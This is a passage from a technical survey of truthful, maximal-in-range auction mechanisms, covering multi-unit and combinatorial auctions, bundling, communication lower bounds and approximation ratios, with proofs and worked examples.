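The proof that the ratio is at most 2 starts from an optimal allocation that hands out all the items. Let j be the bidder who receives the most, which is at least m/n items. If j accounts for at least half the optimal welfare, giving everything to j achieves at least half, and this allocation is in the range. Otherwise the other bidders account for more than half, and we can take away all of j's items and use them to round each other bidder's share up to a whole number of bundles. This takes fewer than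 b extra items per bidder, so fewer than nb in total, and j's former share covers it because nb is at most m/n. Everyone except j now has at least as many items as before, so the new allocation also achieves at least half the optimum.

(The last step assumes that the remainder is smaller than a regular bundle, which is certain if m is at least n⁴. With fewer items, the auctioneer should cut the remainder into further bundles of size b as far as it goes. If m is below n², the formula gives b = 0, and she can simply sell the items singly and find the exact optimum.)

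Suppose there are 20 items and two bidders. Red values 7 or more items at 10, and Blue values 13 or more at 8. The optimal allocation gives Red 7 items and Blue 13, for a welfare of 18. The mechanism makes four bundles of five. Red needs two bundles and Blue needs three, so the mechanism can't satisfy both. The best allocation in its range serves Red alone, for a welfare of 10. Without Red, the best welfare would be 8, so Red pays 8 and has a utility of 2. The ratio of optimal welfare to the mechanism's welfare is 1.8 on this input, and would be 2 if Blue's value were also 10.

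Blue gets nothing and pays nothing, even though there are 13 items that Red does not need. Lying would not help Blue, because no report gives it a positive utility. Whatever Blue reports, its payment is 10 (the value Red could get alone) minus Red's value for what Red receives. Blue needs at least three bundles to get anything useful, which leaves Red with at most one. One bundle is worthless to Red, so Blue would pay 10 for something worth 8. This would happen if Blue claimed to value 13 items at 11. If Blue instead claimed to need only 10 items, each bidder would get two bundles and Blue would pay nothing, but 10 items are worthless to Blue.

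### Why a better ratio is out of reach

The example might suggest adding the allocation (7, 13) to the range. But the designer does not know which quantities the bidders will need, and with two bidders a single missing allocation already costs a factor of 2. Suppose the range lacks the allocation that gives q items to the first bidder and m − q to the second, with neither number zero. Let the first bidder value q or more items at 1 and fewer at 0, and let the second value m − q or more at 1 and fewer at 0. The missing allocation achieves 2, and every other allocation achieves at most 1. (If the missing allocation gives everything to one bidder, let only that bidder care, and only about the full set. The mechanism then achieves nothing at all.)

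With two bidders, a ratio below 2 therefore requires a range that contains every complete allocation, so the mechanism must find the exact optimum. The same limit applies with more bidders, since all but two may value everything at 0.

Nisan shows that finding the exact optimum for two bidders takes at least 2m − 2 value queries. Suppose both bidders value k items at k, so that every complete split is worth m. If the auctioneer never asks one bidder about some quantity z between 1 and m − 1, that bidder's value for z items could be z + 1 instead of z, and then the only optimal split gives that bidder exactly z items.

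The difficulty remains with other kinds of question. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal proved that the bidders must exchange a number of bits proportional to m, even just to find the optimal welfare. An elementary proof, close to the one in Nisan's survey, uses a large family of pairs of valuations.

For each set S of numbers between 1 and m − 1, let v_S(k) be k + 1 if k is in S, and k otherwise. Let S* be the set of numbers k in the same range for which m − k is not in S. The first bidder has valuation v_S and the second has v_S*. If all m items are allocated and both bidders get at least one, then exactly one bidder's value is one more than the number of items they get, and the other's value equals the number they get. The optimal welfare is therefore m + 1 for every choice of S.

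Suppose that for two different sets S and T, the bidders exchange the same messages on the pair (v_S, v_S*) as on the pair (v_T, v_T*). They must then exchange those messages on the mixed pairs (v_S, v_T*) and (v_T, v_S*) too, because each bidder's next message depends only on her own valuation and the messages so far, so at every step the bidder whose turn it is acts as she did in one of the original pairs. The protocol therefore also announces m + 1 for the mixed pairs. But some number x belongs to only one of the sets, say S. On the pair (v_S, v_T*), giving x items to the first bidder earns both bonuses, for a welfare of m + 2, so the announcement is wrong.

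Each of the 2^(m−1) sets therefore needs its own sequence of messages, and at least one of these sequences must be m − 1 bits long. The proof concerns the optimal welfare as well as the allocation, so the limit holds for every truthful VCG-based mechanism. Nisan adds that the limit of 2 also applies to affine maximisers.

For a billion items, m − 1 bits are about 125 megabytes, which any modern network can carry. Nisan acknowledges that computation becomes a bottleneck for identical items only when there are very many of them, whereas for different items it becomes one at modest sizes. The limit of 2 matters mainly because it isolates the conflict between incentives and computation. When incentives are ignored, the knapsack scheme gets arbitrarily close to the optimum with few questions.

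### Bidders who submit short lists

Bidders in real auctions often submit only a few pairs, each consisting of a quantity and a price. Dobzinski and Nisan call a bidder k-minded if she submits at most k pairs. Her value for q items is the highest price she lists for a quantity of at most q. For instance, a bidder who lists (100, 5) and (300, 20) values 250 items at 5.

The communication bound no longer applies to such bidders, because they can send their lists. With two bidders, or any fixed number, a mechanism can find an optimal allocation efficiently by trying every combination of one pair from each list. With many bidders the problem remains NP-hard, because it includes knapsack as a special case, but a mechanism can now search a richer range efficiently.

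For a fixed number t, an allocation belongs to this range if some set T of at most t bidders receives arbitrary quantities, totalling l items, and every other bidder receives a whole number of bundles. The bundle size is (m − l)/(n − t)², rounded down but never less than 1, so there are at most (n − t)² bundles. The range does not depend on the bids, because any t bidders may form T and receive any quantities.

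The algorithm tries each set T and, for its members, each combination of quantities from their lists. For each combination, it allocates bundles of the remaining items optimally among the other bidders, using a table like the ones above. It can ignore quantities that are not on the lists because items beyond a listed quantity add no value for a member of T, and returning them to the pool cannot make the other bidders' bundles smaller. The search therefore finds the highest welfare in the range.

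For the ratio, take an optimal allocation and let T contain the t bidders with the highest values in it. They keep their exact shares. Among the others, remove the bidder j with the most items and use j's share to round the rest up, as before. At least t bidders have values no lower than j's, so j accounts for at most 1/(t + 1) of the optimal welfare, and the ratio is at most (t + 1)/t. (As before, the bundles are certain to suffice when the remaining items divide evenly or are numerous. A more general construction, described below, also covers the other cases.)

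The designer can get as close to the optimum as she likes by choosing t large enough. The running time is polynomial in n, log m and k for each fixed t, but it rises steeply with t. A ratio of 1.1 requires t = 10. With 20 bidders who each list five pairs, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten bidders and almost ten million combinations of bids for each choice, so the algorithm must fill in about 1.8 trillion tables.

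No choice of range can avoid this exponential running time unless P = NP. Suppose a range for n bidders lacks some complete allocation (s₁, …, sₙ). Let each bidder i value sᵢ or more items at 1 and fewer at 0. The missing allocation has welfare n and any other has at most n − 1, so the ratio is at least n/(n − 1). If some sᵢ = 0, let those bidders value everything at 0, which only raises the ratio. With ε = 1/n, a fully polynomial scheme would achieve a ratio of 1 + 1/n in time polynomial in n and log m. That ratio is smaller than n/(n − 1), so the scheme's range would have to contain every complete allocation, and it would solve knapsack exactly in polynomial time.

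The argument uses only bidders with a single pair each. Even for these bidders, truthful mechanisms with VCG payments can achieve an approximation scheme but not a fully polynomial one.

### From a few bidders to many

The scheme for short lists combines an exact solution for t bidders with rough bundles for everyone else. Dobzinski and Nisan generalise this into a construction that turns any maximal-in-range algorithm for a few bidders into one for many. It works for any kind of bid from which the auctioneer can find a bidder's value for a given quantity.

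Suppose the designer already has a maximal-in-range algorithm A that serves up to t bidders with approximation ratio ρ. For every set T of at most t bidders, and for every number l from a fixed list, the construction does the following:

- It runs A on the bidders in T with m − l items.
- It cuts the other l items into roughly 2n² equal bundles (or single items, if l is small) and allocates them optimally among the bidders outside T.

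It then outputs the best allocation it has found. The list contains 0, 1, m and the powers of 1 + 1/(2n) up to m, rounded down. It has only about 2n ln m entries, while trying every l from 0 to m would take far too long.

The result is again maximal in range. Once T and l are fixed, the bidders in T and those outside it draw on separate stocks of items, so combining the best allocation for each group gives the best combination available. Taking the maximum over all T and l gives the best allocation in the union of these ranges, none of which depends on the bids.

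To bound the loss, let T again contain the t bidders with the highest values in an optimal allocation, and let r be the number of items the other bidders hold in it. Let l be the largest number on the list that does not exceed r. The entries are close enough together that l is only about r/(2n) below r, and rounding the bidders' shares up to whole bundles uses at most another r/(2n) items. One of the bidders outside T holds more than enough items to cover both. Removing her reduces welfare by at most 1/(t + 1) of the optimum, so the construction achieves at least a fraction 1/ρ − 1/(t + 1) of the optimum.

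With t = 1, the algorithm A is trivial because it gives every item to a single bidder, and ρ = 1. The construction then achieves at least half the optimum for any valuations, which gives a second proof of the ratio of 2. For k-minded bidders, exhaustive search solves the case of t bidders exactly, and the ratio is again (t + 1)/t.

A more expressive kind of bid lists prices per additional item, which may rise or fall as the quantity grows. A bidder might offer 1 for each of the first thousand items and 0.8 for each item after that. In the k-minded format, she would need a separate pair for every quantity to express the same bid. For a fixed number of bidders, Dobzinski and Nisan again find the exact optimum. If two bidders both hold quantities strictly between the points where their prices change, the auctioneer can move items from the one with the lower price to the one with the higher price,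 without losing welfare, until one of them reaches such a point. Some optimal allocation therefore has at most one bidder whose quantity is between these points. The auctioneer considers each bidder in turn as the possible exception, tries every combination of listed quantities for the others, and gives her the remaining items. By the construction, the ratio can be arbitrarily close to 1 for any number of bidders. An earlier scheme by Kothari, Parkes and Suri for a similar kind of bid was fully polynomial, but only approximately truthful.

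The construction also gives a ratio better than 2 for subadditive valuations, where v(s + t) ≤ v(s) + v(t). For a fixed number of bidders, the range restricts all but one bidder to either nothing or a power of 4/3, rounded to a whole number, and the remaining bidder gets what is left. Exhaustive search is feasible because each restricted bidder has only about log m permitted quantities.

This range contains an allocation with at least three quarters of the optimal welfare. Number the bidders by the size of their shares in an optimal allocation, largest first, and suppose that the odd-numbered bidders account for at least half the welfare. Cut each even-numbered bidder's share to the smallest permitted quantity that is at least half of it. This frees about a third of the share or more, which is enough to round up the share of the next odd-numbered bidder, since that share is no larger and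 needs to grow by at most about a third. Bidder 1 takes the leftovers and ends up with at least her original share. The odd-numbered bidders lose nothing, and by subadditivity the even-numbered ones keep at least half their value, so the total loss is at most a quarter of the optimal welfare. If the even-numbered bidders account for more of the welfare, the two groups swap roles.

With any number of bidders, the construction loses another 1/(t + 1), so the ratio is just above 4/3. (Dobzinski and Nisan's article prints the achieved fraction as 3/4 + ε, but the construction yields 3/4 minus a small constant.)

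This is almost the best possible. Suppose a range for two bidders lacks the complete allocation (s, m − s). Let the first bidder value s or more items at 2 and any smaller positive number at 1, and let the second do the same with m − s. Both valuations are subadditive. The optimum is 4, and the mechanism achieves at most 3. A mechanism with a ratio below 4/3 must therefore again find the exact optimum for two bidders. Subadditivity does not reduce the communication needed to find it, because adding v(m) to the value of every positive quantity makes any valuation v subadditive. For the valuations v_S above, this adds the same amount to the welfare of every split that gives both bidders something, so the bidders still need communication of order m.

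### Several kinds of item

Sellers often have many units of each of a few different goods. Spectrum licences are an example, if licences for the same region count as identical. *Mechanisms for Multi-unit Combinatorial Auctions with a Few Distinct Goods* (Krysta, Telelis and Ventre, 2015) extended the bundling method to a fixed number d of such goods. For general valuations, the mechanism cuts the supply of each good into about n² bundles and has an approximation ratio of d + 1.

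The extra loss arises because the proof may have to remove up to d bidders, since a different bidder may hold the most of each good. With one good, removing a single bidder frees enough items to round up the others. Either one of the removed bidders accounts for at least 1/(d + 1) of the optimal welfare and can receive every item, or the remaining bidders together account for at least that much. The only lower limit that Krysta and colleagues cite for this case is 2, from a single good, and they leave the gap open. They get arbitrarily close to the optimum for submodular bidders, who value extra units less the more they already have, by restricting most quantities to powers of 1 + ε.

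A seller who can occasionally oversell can achieve at least the best welfare possible within the supply. Suppose each of n bidders lists the combinations of quantities she wants. The mechanism rounds every quantity down to a multiple of ε/n times the supply of that good, then finds the allocation with the highest true value that fits after rounding. Every allocation that really fits also fits after rounding, so the welfare is at least the true optimum. Up to n winners may each take slightly more than the rounded figure, so the mechanism may promise up to about 1 + ε times the supply. It therefore suits a seller with spare stock, but not one with a fixed number of licences. Krysta and colleagues prove that the mechanism is maximal in range, and its running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

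### Single-minded bidders and other payments

If each bidder is known to want one particular quantity, a truthful mechanism can exceed the approximation limits of mechanisms that use VCG payments, without selling more items than are available. *Approximation techniques for utilitarian mechanism design* (Briest, Krysta and Vöcking, 2005) gives such a mechanism, a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme that rounds bidders' values.

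A single-minded bidder submits a quantity and a price, and either wins that quantity or loses. Nisan explains that a mechanism for such bidders is truthful if its algorithm is monotone, meaning that a winner still wins if she offers more money or asks for fewer items, and if each winner pays the lowest price at which she would still have won. These conditions are much weaker than optimising over a range. The threshold price does not depend on the price she offers, so by bidding her true value she wins exactly when that value exceeds the threshold, which is what she wants. Asking for more items than she needs cannot lower the threshold, and asking for fewer would leave her with a useless quantity.

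Rounding values down to multiples of a fixed δ is monotone, but the usual scheme sets δ = εV/n, where V is the highest bid, so a bidder can change the rounding by changing her bid. In Nisan's example there are 12 items and seven bidders. Three bidders each offer 7 for four items, and the other four each offer 5.9 for three items. With ε = 1, δ is 1, and the rounded totals are 21 for the group of three and 20 for the group of four, so the group of three wins. If one of its members raises her offer to 7.1, δ rises to about 1.014. In units of the new δ, her bid still counts as 7, but her two partners' bids count as 6 each. The totals become 19 and 20, so her higher offer makes her lose.

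Briest, Krysta and Vöcking solve this by trying every power of 2 as δ and keeping the allocation with the highest rounded value. Each run caps the rounded values at a fixed multiple of δ, which keeps its running time small. Only a limited number of runs can affect the outcome. If δ is larger than the highest bid, every value rounds to 0, and if δ is very small, the cap keeps the total below what the highest bidder alone contributes in another run. The auctioneer can therefore skip the other runs and still get the same outcome as from trying all powers of 2, a set that no bid can affect.

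Choosing the best of several monotone algorithms is not always monotone, since a higher bid might shift the choice to a run in which the bidder loses. That cannot happen here, because raising a bidder's price can increase an allocation's total only if she wins in it. The resulting mechanism is truthful and comes within any chosen factor 1/(1 − ε) of the optimum, in time polynomial in n, log m and 1/ε.

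The proof that such a scheme would imply P = NP applies only to VCG payments, so it does not rule out this mechanism, which charges threshold prices and uses an algorithm that is not maximal in range. But the technique depends on each bidder having only one price to misreport, and Nisan notes that it fails even for bidders with two pairs.

For general valuations, *Multi-Unit Auctions* (2010) names as the main open problem whether a better deterministic truthful mechanism exists with payments other than VCG. None exists for two bidders if the seller must always allocate every item. *Mechanism design augmented with output advice* (2024) still gives 2 as the best known ratio. The question concerns only deterministic mechanisms, since *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009) presents a randomised fully polynomial-time approximation scheme that is truthful for bidders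 who maximise their expected utility.

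## Auctions of different items with unrestricted valuations

When items differ, a designer who sells them in bundles has to decide which items to group together without knowing what each bidder will want. The oldest maximal-in-range mechanism for unrestricted valuations divides the m items arbitrarily into about log m bundles of equal size and finds the best allocation of whole bundles. Its approximation ratio is of order m/√log m, and for about twenty years no deterministic truthful mechanism with polynomial communication did better.

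### Bundles that bidders choose for themselves

The mechanism came out of research on equilibria in the ordinary VCG auction, where bidders may report a value for every one of the 2^m sets of items. In *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2001) looked for equilibria in which bidders report far fewer values. These equilibria are "ex post", meaning that a bidder could not gain by deviating, even knowing everyone's valuation, provided that the others follow their equilibrium strategies. Reporting every value truthfully is one such equilibrium, but there are many others, some of which need much less communication.

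Suppose the bidders agree on a partition of the items into bundles and report values only for unions of bundles. Any other set then counts as worth no more than the whole bundles inside it. If everyone else keeps to this agreement, bidder i loses nothing by doing the same. In any allocation that is optimal for her full valuation and the others' reports, we can trim the others' shares to whole bundles without lowering their reported values. We can then give i everything that remains, which is also a union of whole bundles, so she does not need to report values for other sets.

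This argument works for any family of sets that contains the complement of each of its members and the union of any two disjoint members. Holzman and colleagues call such a family a quasi-field, and prove that no other family works once there are three or more bidders. For instance, let the items be a, b, c and d, and let the family consist of {a}, {d}, {a, b, c}, {b, c, d}, the full set and the empty set. One bidder wants a, another wants d and a third wants b and c together. The third can only ask for a set that also includes a or d, so the auctioneer may serve the other two and leave b and c unsold. An honest report would have won her both items for nothing. (The result assumes that extra items never lower a set's value. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) describes a further equilibrium, in which different bidders report on different sets, for a model without such restrictions.)

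The seller can announce the partition herself and refuse reports on other sets, rather than wait for bidders to settle on an equilibrium of this kind. The auction is then maximal in range, and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

The seller may earn more by bundling the items. Suppose one bidder wants only a television and another only a camera, each at a value of 1. VCG gives both bidders what they want and charges nothing. If the seller offers the items only as a bundle, the two bidders compete and the winner pays 1, although welfare falls from 2 to 1. If two such bidders want each item, selling the items separately raises 2 and the bundle raises only 1.

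### What bundling costs

With k bundles, each bidder reports at most 2^k values. The auctioneer can find the best allocation using the same kind of table as for identical items, but with an entry for each set of bundles instead of each quantity. For each bidder she compares 3^k combinations, because every bundle goes to that bidder, to earlier bidders or to neither. Taking k = log₂ m keeps both numbers polynomial in m, because 2^k is m and 3^k is about m^1.58. With 1,024 items, there are ten bundles and each bidder reports at most 1,024 values.

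Bundling reduces welfare when bidders want items from several bundles. Suppose there are 16 items in four bundles, A, B, C and D, of four items each. Each of eight bidders wants one particular pair of items, which is worth 1 to that bidder, and no two pairs overlap. Four of the pairs combine an item from A with one from B, and the other four combine an item from C with one from D. The optimal allocation serves all eight bidders. But the mechanism allocates only whole bundles, so each bidder needs either both A and B or both C and D, and the mechanism can serve only two bidders.

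This partition does even worse on other inputs. Suppose two bidders each want a pair of items split between A and B, two want a pair split between A and C, and two want a pair split between B and C. Any two of these six bidders need a common bundle, so the mechanism serves only one of them, while the optimal allocation serves all six.

Holzman and colleagues prove that conflicts of this kind determine the worst-case ratio exactly, for any partition. It equals the largest s for which there are s sets of bundles such that

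- any two of the sets share a bundle, and
- no bundle appears in more of the sets than it has items.

Given such sets, we can build a bad input by letting each of s bidders want one item from every bundle in her set, with no item wanted twice. No input gives a ratio worse than s. To prove this, we start from an optimal allocation and round each bidder's share up to whole bundles. We then sort the bidders into as few groups as possible such that no two bidders in a group need the same bundle. The mechanism can serve any one group in full, so its ratio is at most the number of groups. Any two groups need some common bundle, or we could have merged them, and a bundle with b items can be needed by at most b groups. The groups' needs therefore satisfy both conditions, so there are at most s groups.

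If all k bundles have m/k items, then s is at most m/√k. Let h be the number of bundles in the smallest of the s sets. Every set contains at least one of these h bundles, and each bundle appears in at most m/k sets, so s ≤ hm/k. Every set also contains at least h bundles, and the bundles appear at most m times in total, so s ≤ m/h. The product of the two bounds is m²/k, so the smaller is at most m/√k. Setting k = log m gives the ratio above.

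A better-chosen partition can sometimes lower the ratio slightly. Seven bundles of three items each have a ratio of exactly 7, because there are seven sets of three bundles such that any two sets share exactly one bundle (the lines of the Fano plane). Holzman and colleagues found that moving one item from one bundle to another, so that the sizes are 2, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, reduces the ratio to 6. But Qiu and Weinberg note that no single partition into k parts can achieve a ratio of lower order than m/√k.

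Quasi-fields that do not come from a partition can achieve the same ratio with fewer sets. For example, if the items are split into two halves and bidders report on every set that takes equally many items from each half, the ratio is 2, and with ten or more items this family contains fewer sets than any partition with the same ratio generates. However, a bundling equilibrium with polynomially many sets cannot have a ratio better than order m/log m. If m bidders each want a different single item, a ratio of m/k requires the family to contain k disjoint non-empty sets, one for each of k winners, and hence all 2^k unions of them. With polynomially many sets, k is therefore at most of order log m.

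### Many partitions at once

In the example with eight bidders, a different partition would have doubled the welfare. If the wanted pairs are {a₁, b₁} to {a₄, b₄} and {c₁, d₁} to {c₄, d₄}, the designer could have divided the items into four chunks, each consisting of aⱼ, bⱼ, cⱼ and dⱼ. Each chunk contains one item from each old bundle and two complete pairs, so the mechanism can serve four bidders, one per chunk. The designer would have needed luck to choose this partition. With a different matching of items from the old bundles, no chunk might have contained a complete pair, and the mechanism could again have served only two bidders.

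Qiu and Weinberg's mechanism avoids the choice by allowing many partitions. Before the auction, the designer lists z partitions, each into r chunks. An allocation is in the range if it hands out whole chunks of any one listed partition. The bidders report their values for every union of chunks in every partition, and the auctioneer fills in one such table per partition and keeps the best allocation found. This allocation is the best in a union of fixed ranges, so the mechanism is maximal in range.

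A partition separates a set of items if it puts each of them in a different chunk. The auctioneer can then divide these items among the bidders in any way by assigning whole chunks. If the list has a separating partition for every set of r items, the range "shatters" every such set, which means that its allocations include every way of dividing those items among the bidders.

Random partitions provide such a list. Put each item into one of the r chunks at random. A given set of r items can fall into the chunks in r^r ways, of which r! separate it, so the probability of separation is

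p = r!/r^r ≥ e^(−r).

For r = 4 this is 24/256, or about 9 per cent. The probability that z independent partitions all fail to separate the set is (1 − p)^z, which is at most e^(−pz). There are fewer than m^r sets of r items (for r ≥ 2), so if z is at least e^r · r · ln m, the expected number of sets that no partition separates is below 1. Some list of z partitions must therefore separate every set of r items, since otherwise the expected number would be at least 1. It also separates every smaller set, because each is contained in a set of r items.

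The approximation ratio follows from a slight rearrangement of Qiu and Weinberg's proof. The proof starts from an optimal allocation, with each bidder as a group of one, and merges any two groups that hold at most r items between them until no such pair remains. At most one group then holds r/2 items or fewer, so there are fewer than 2m/r + 1 groups. Each group is either a single bidder or several bidders who together hold at most r items. The mechanism can give a single bidder everything, and it can give several bidders all their items by using a partition that separates those items. Its welfare is therefore at least what any one group contributes to the optimum, so the ratio is less than 2m/r + 1.

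Each bidder answers at most 2^r questions per partition, or about (2e)^r · r · ln m in total. Setting r = 2γ, with γ at least log m, gives a ratio of order m/γ with communication 2^O(γ). With polynomial communication, the ratio is of order m/log m. The advantage over a single partition grows with the communication budget. If γ is a small constant fraction of m, the new mechanism has a constant ratio, while a single partition into a comparable number of bundles still has a ratio of order √m.

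With 1,024 items and ten chunks, about 150,000 random partitions are enough, using the exact value of p. They lower the guaranteed ratio only from a little over 300 with one partition to 205, and each bidder has to answer some 150 million questions instead of a thousand. The mechanism is more useful for showing how good a range can be in theory than as a practical auction.

The proof shows that a good list exists but does not construct one, and Qiu and Weinberg know of no explicit polynomial-time construction. A designer can instead draw the partitions at random before the auction. The mechanism is truthful whichever list she draws, because it is maximal in range for any list fixed in advance. An unlucky draw can only weaken the approximation guarantee, and a longer list makes this very unlikely. With 180,000 partitions in the example, the probability that some set of ten items remains unseparated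 is below one in 50,000. A good list also works for every later auction with the same number of items, whatever the bids. Qiu and Weinberg stress that this is better than achieving a good ratio only with constant probability, because repeating a truthful mechanism until it succeeds can disturb the incentives.

### Dobzinski's question and the limits of value queries

In 2007 the best known ratio for truthful mechanisms was m/√log m, while algorithms for honest bidders achieved order √m. Dobzinski's main open question was whether a polynomial-time maximal-in-range algorithm could also reach √m. A positive answer would have meant that requiring truthfulness would worsen the ratio by at most a constant factor.

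He pointed out that the existing designs could not provide one because they used only value queries, which are too weak even when everyone is honest. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) compared value queries with demand queries, in which the auctioneer quotes prices and asks which set the bidder would buy. Polynomially many demand queries approximate the optimum as well as any polynomial amount of communication can. Weaker queries do not, and for value queries the best possible ratio is of order m/log m.

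The reason is that an auctioneer using value queries rarely finds a small hidden set. Suppose the auctioneer makes q value queries in total. Choose a number t and randomly pick n = ⌊m/t⌋ disjoint sets T₁, …, Tₙ of t items each. Bidder i values a set at 1 if it contains Tᵢ or has more than m/2 items, and at 0 otherwise. The optimal allocation gives every bidder her hidden set, for a welfare of n.

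A question about a set of more than m/2 items always gets the answer 1. A smaller set contains Tᵢ with probability at most 2^(−t), so the answer is almost certainly 0. As long as the auctioneer receives only these predictable answers, her later questions and final allocation are predictable too. In that allocation, at most one bidder receives more than m/2 items, and each of the others receives her hidden set with probability at most 2^(−t). If q + n < 2^t, then for some choice of hidden sets every answer matches the prediction and no bidder with at most m/2 items receives her hidden set. The auctioneer then achieves a welfare of at most 1, and the ratio is at least n. For polynomially many questions, t need only be of order log m, which makes n of order m/log m.

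For example, an auctioneer with 1,024 items who may ask at most a million questions cannot guarantee a ratio below 51. The argument doesn't involve payments or lying, so the bound holds even when bidders are honest. The many-partitions mechanism uses only value queries and has a ratio of the same order, so requiring truthfulness worsens the best achievable ratio by at most a constant factor in this model.

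This left open whether a maximal-in-range algorithm could do better with other kinds of question. Dobzinski thought progress would probably need new techniques, and suggested iterative algorithms. Qiu and Weinberg have since answered no to his question, by proving that order m/log m is the best that maximal-in-range mechanisms can achieve with polynomial communication of any kind. Qiu has extended the bound to all deterministic dominant-strategy protocols, but adds that no non-trivial lower bound is known for deterministic truthful mechanisms in general.

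Dobzinski also described a setting where the value-query bound does not apply. Suppose everyone knows the k sets that each bidder might want, and only the values are private, so the auctioneer can ask for them all. In 2007 the power of maximal-in-range algorithms was unknown even for k = 1, and the best known truthful mechanism of any kind for k = 2 was the one with log m bundles. He left it as an exercise to show that a maximal-in-range algorithm with ratio α for k = 1 gives one with ratio kα for larger k. One solution numbers each bidder's sets from 1 to k. For each number j, the auctioneer runs the algorithm as if every bidder wanted only her j-th set, then trims each bidder's share to exactly that set, or to nothing if the share does not contain it. The auctioneer keeps the best of the k outcomes. For some j, the bidders who receive their j-th set in an optimal allocation account for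 at least 1/k of its welfare, which gives the ratio kα.

### Items that only two bidders can use

Much smaller ratios are possible if the designer knows that few bidders could use each item. For example, a council might sell strips of land that lie between farms, where only the two adjoining farmers can use each strip. The farmers are then the nodes of a graph, and the strips are its edges. In 2026 Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and colleagues found several truthful mechanisms with restricted ranges for such auctions, in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions in Graphs*. The mechanisms described below all allow general valuations and need only polynomial communication.

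Suppose the bidders fall into two groups such that no two members of the same group compete for an item. The range then needs only two allocations. One gives every member of the first group all the items she could use, and the other does the same for the second group. Each bidder announces a single number, her value for everything she could use. One of the groups accounts for at least half the optimal welfare, and its members lose nothing by receiving more items, so the ratio is at most 2. With k groups, the same method gives a ratio of k. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that no protocol with polynomial communication can guarantee a better constant in this setting, even with honest bidders.

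If the graph is a tree, the bidders can run VCG without restricting the allocations. One bidder serves as the root, and the procedure works inwards from the leaves. Each other bidder announces the best total value for her branch if she gets the item she shares with the next bidder towards the root, and the best total if that bidder gets it. She can compute both from her own valuation and the numbers announced further out, although this may take her a long time. The root then announces the optimum.

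We can combine the two methods for graphs that are close to trees. We can build a graph by starting with k nodes that are all linked to one another and adding nodes one at a time, linking each to k existing nodes that are also all linked to one another. A graph has treewidth at most k if we can obtain it by deleting edges from a graph built this way. We can colour such a graph with k + 1 colours so that linked nodes have different colours. The nodes of any two colours then form one or more trees, because each new node of one colour has at most one earlier neighbour of the other.

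The mechanism considers every pair of colours. For each pair, it gives the bidders of those two colours all the items they share with bidders of other colours, and allocates the items they share with each other by the protocol for trees. It then keeps the best outcome over all pairs. The two colours with the highest welfare in an optimal allocation account for at least 2/(k + 1) of the total, so the ratio is (k + 1)/2. For k = 2 this is 1.5, while the best lower bound is 1.25. As k grows, the lower bound only rises towards 2, so a large gap remains.

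For arbitrary graphs, knowing who can use each item does not help in the worst case. Christodoulou and colleagues prove that when each pair of n bidders shares one item, achieving a ratio of n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, takes exponential communication even if the bidders are honest. Giving every item to one bidder already achieves a ratio of n. This graph has m = n(n − 1)/2 items, so n is of order √m, which is also the order of the best ratio for honest bidders in auctions without any graph structure.

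## Auctions in which items do not complement each other

A bidder with an unrestricted valuation may get no value from a set of items until she has all of them, but if a subadditive bidder wants a set of k items, at least one of them is worth at least 1/k of the whole set to her. Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira (2005) used this fact in *Approximation Algorithms for Combinatorial Auctions with Complement-Free Bidders* to design a maximal-in-range mechanism with an approximation ratio of order √m.

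### Everything or a single item

The range contains every allocation that gives all the items to one bidder, and every allocation that gives each bidder at most one item. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Ask each bidder for her value for every single item and for the complete set.
2. Find the best way to give each bidder at most one item. This is a maximum-weight matching between bidders and items, which standard algorithms find in polynomial time.
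3. Compare the value of this matching with the highest value that any bidder reports for the complete set, and choose the better allocation.
4. Charge VCG payments calculated over the same range.

Each bidder answers only m + 1 value queries. Buchfuhrer and Umans (2009), in *Limits on the Social Welfare of Maximal-In-Range Auction Mechanisms*, give a short proof that the ratio is at most min(n, 2√m). The bound of n comes from the allocations that give everything to one bidder. For the bound of 2√m, they call a bidder large if she receives at least √m items in a fixed optimal allocation, and small otherwise. At most √m bidders are large.

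- If the large bidders account for at least half the optimal welfare, one of them accounts for at least 1/(2√m) of it. Giving her all the items achieves at least as much.
- Otherwise the small bidders account for more than half. Let each of them keep only her favourite item from her share. By subadditivity, the share is worth at most the sum of the values of its items. There are fewer than √m of these, so the favourite is worth at least 1/√m of the share. The favourites form a matching, which achieves at least 1/(2√m) of the optimum.

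The proof needs subadditivity only for the small bidders. Without it, m/2 bidders might each want a different pair of items and have no use for a single one. Every matching would then be worthless, so the mechanism would serve only one of the m/2 bidders.

Suppose there are nine items, split into three disjoint triples, and three bidders, each of whom values a different triple at 1 per item. The optimal allocation gives every bidder her triple, for a welfare of 9. Giving all the items to one bidder achieves a welfare of 3, as does the best matching, so the ratio is 3, or √9.

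No input with nine items gives a worse ratio, because a slightly different calculation removes the factor of 2 from the bound. Let bidder i receive sᵢ items worth wᵢ to her in an optimal allocation, and leave out the bidders who receive nothing. Let A be the highest value for the complete set and M the value of the best matching. Subadditivity implies that M is at least the sum of the wᵢ/sᵢ. Since no wᵢ exceeds A, the sum of the wᵢsᵢ is at most Am. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

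Σ wᵢ = Σ √(wᵢ/sᵢ) · √(wᵢsᵢ) ≤ √(Σ wᵢ/sᵢ) · √(Σ wᵢsᵢ) ≤ √(M · A · m).

The optimum is therefore at most √m times the larger of A and M. When m is a perfect square, an auction with √m bidders who each want a separate set of √m items reaches this bound.

Suppose the mechanism breaks the tie in the nine-item example in favour of the matching, so each bidder gets one item worth 1. Without any one of them, the other two could get a total value of 3, because one of them could have everything. With her, they get 2, so she pays 1 and gains nothing. Six items stay unsold although each has a bidder who wants it, whereas ordinary VCG would have given all three bidders their triples for free. The auctioneer cannot fix this by giving the leftover items to whoever reports the highest value for them, because bidders would then exaggerate to win free items.

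### The cost of asking about small sets

With more communication, 2^γ, the designer can ask about more sets. The direct extension lets each bidder receive up to q items instead of one. A small bidder then keeps her favourite q items, and the ratio falls to order √(m/q).

But the number of sets grows quickly with q. With 1,024 items, there are 524,800 sets of one or two items, and allowing triples adds another 178 million. Allowing triples improves the ratio by a factor of only about √3 over single items. Qiu and Weinberg calculate that 2^γ communication allows sets of size about γ/log(m/γ). With polynomial communication, q is therefore a constant and the ratio is still of order √m.

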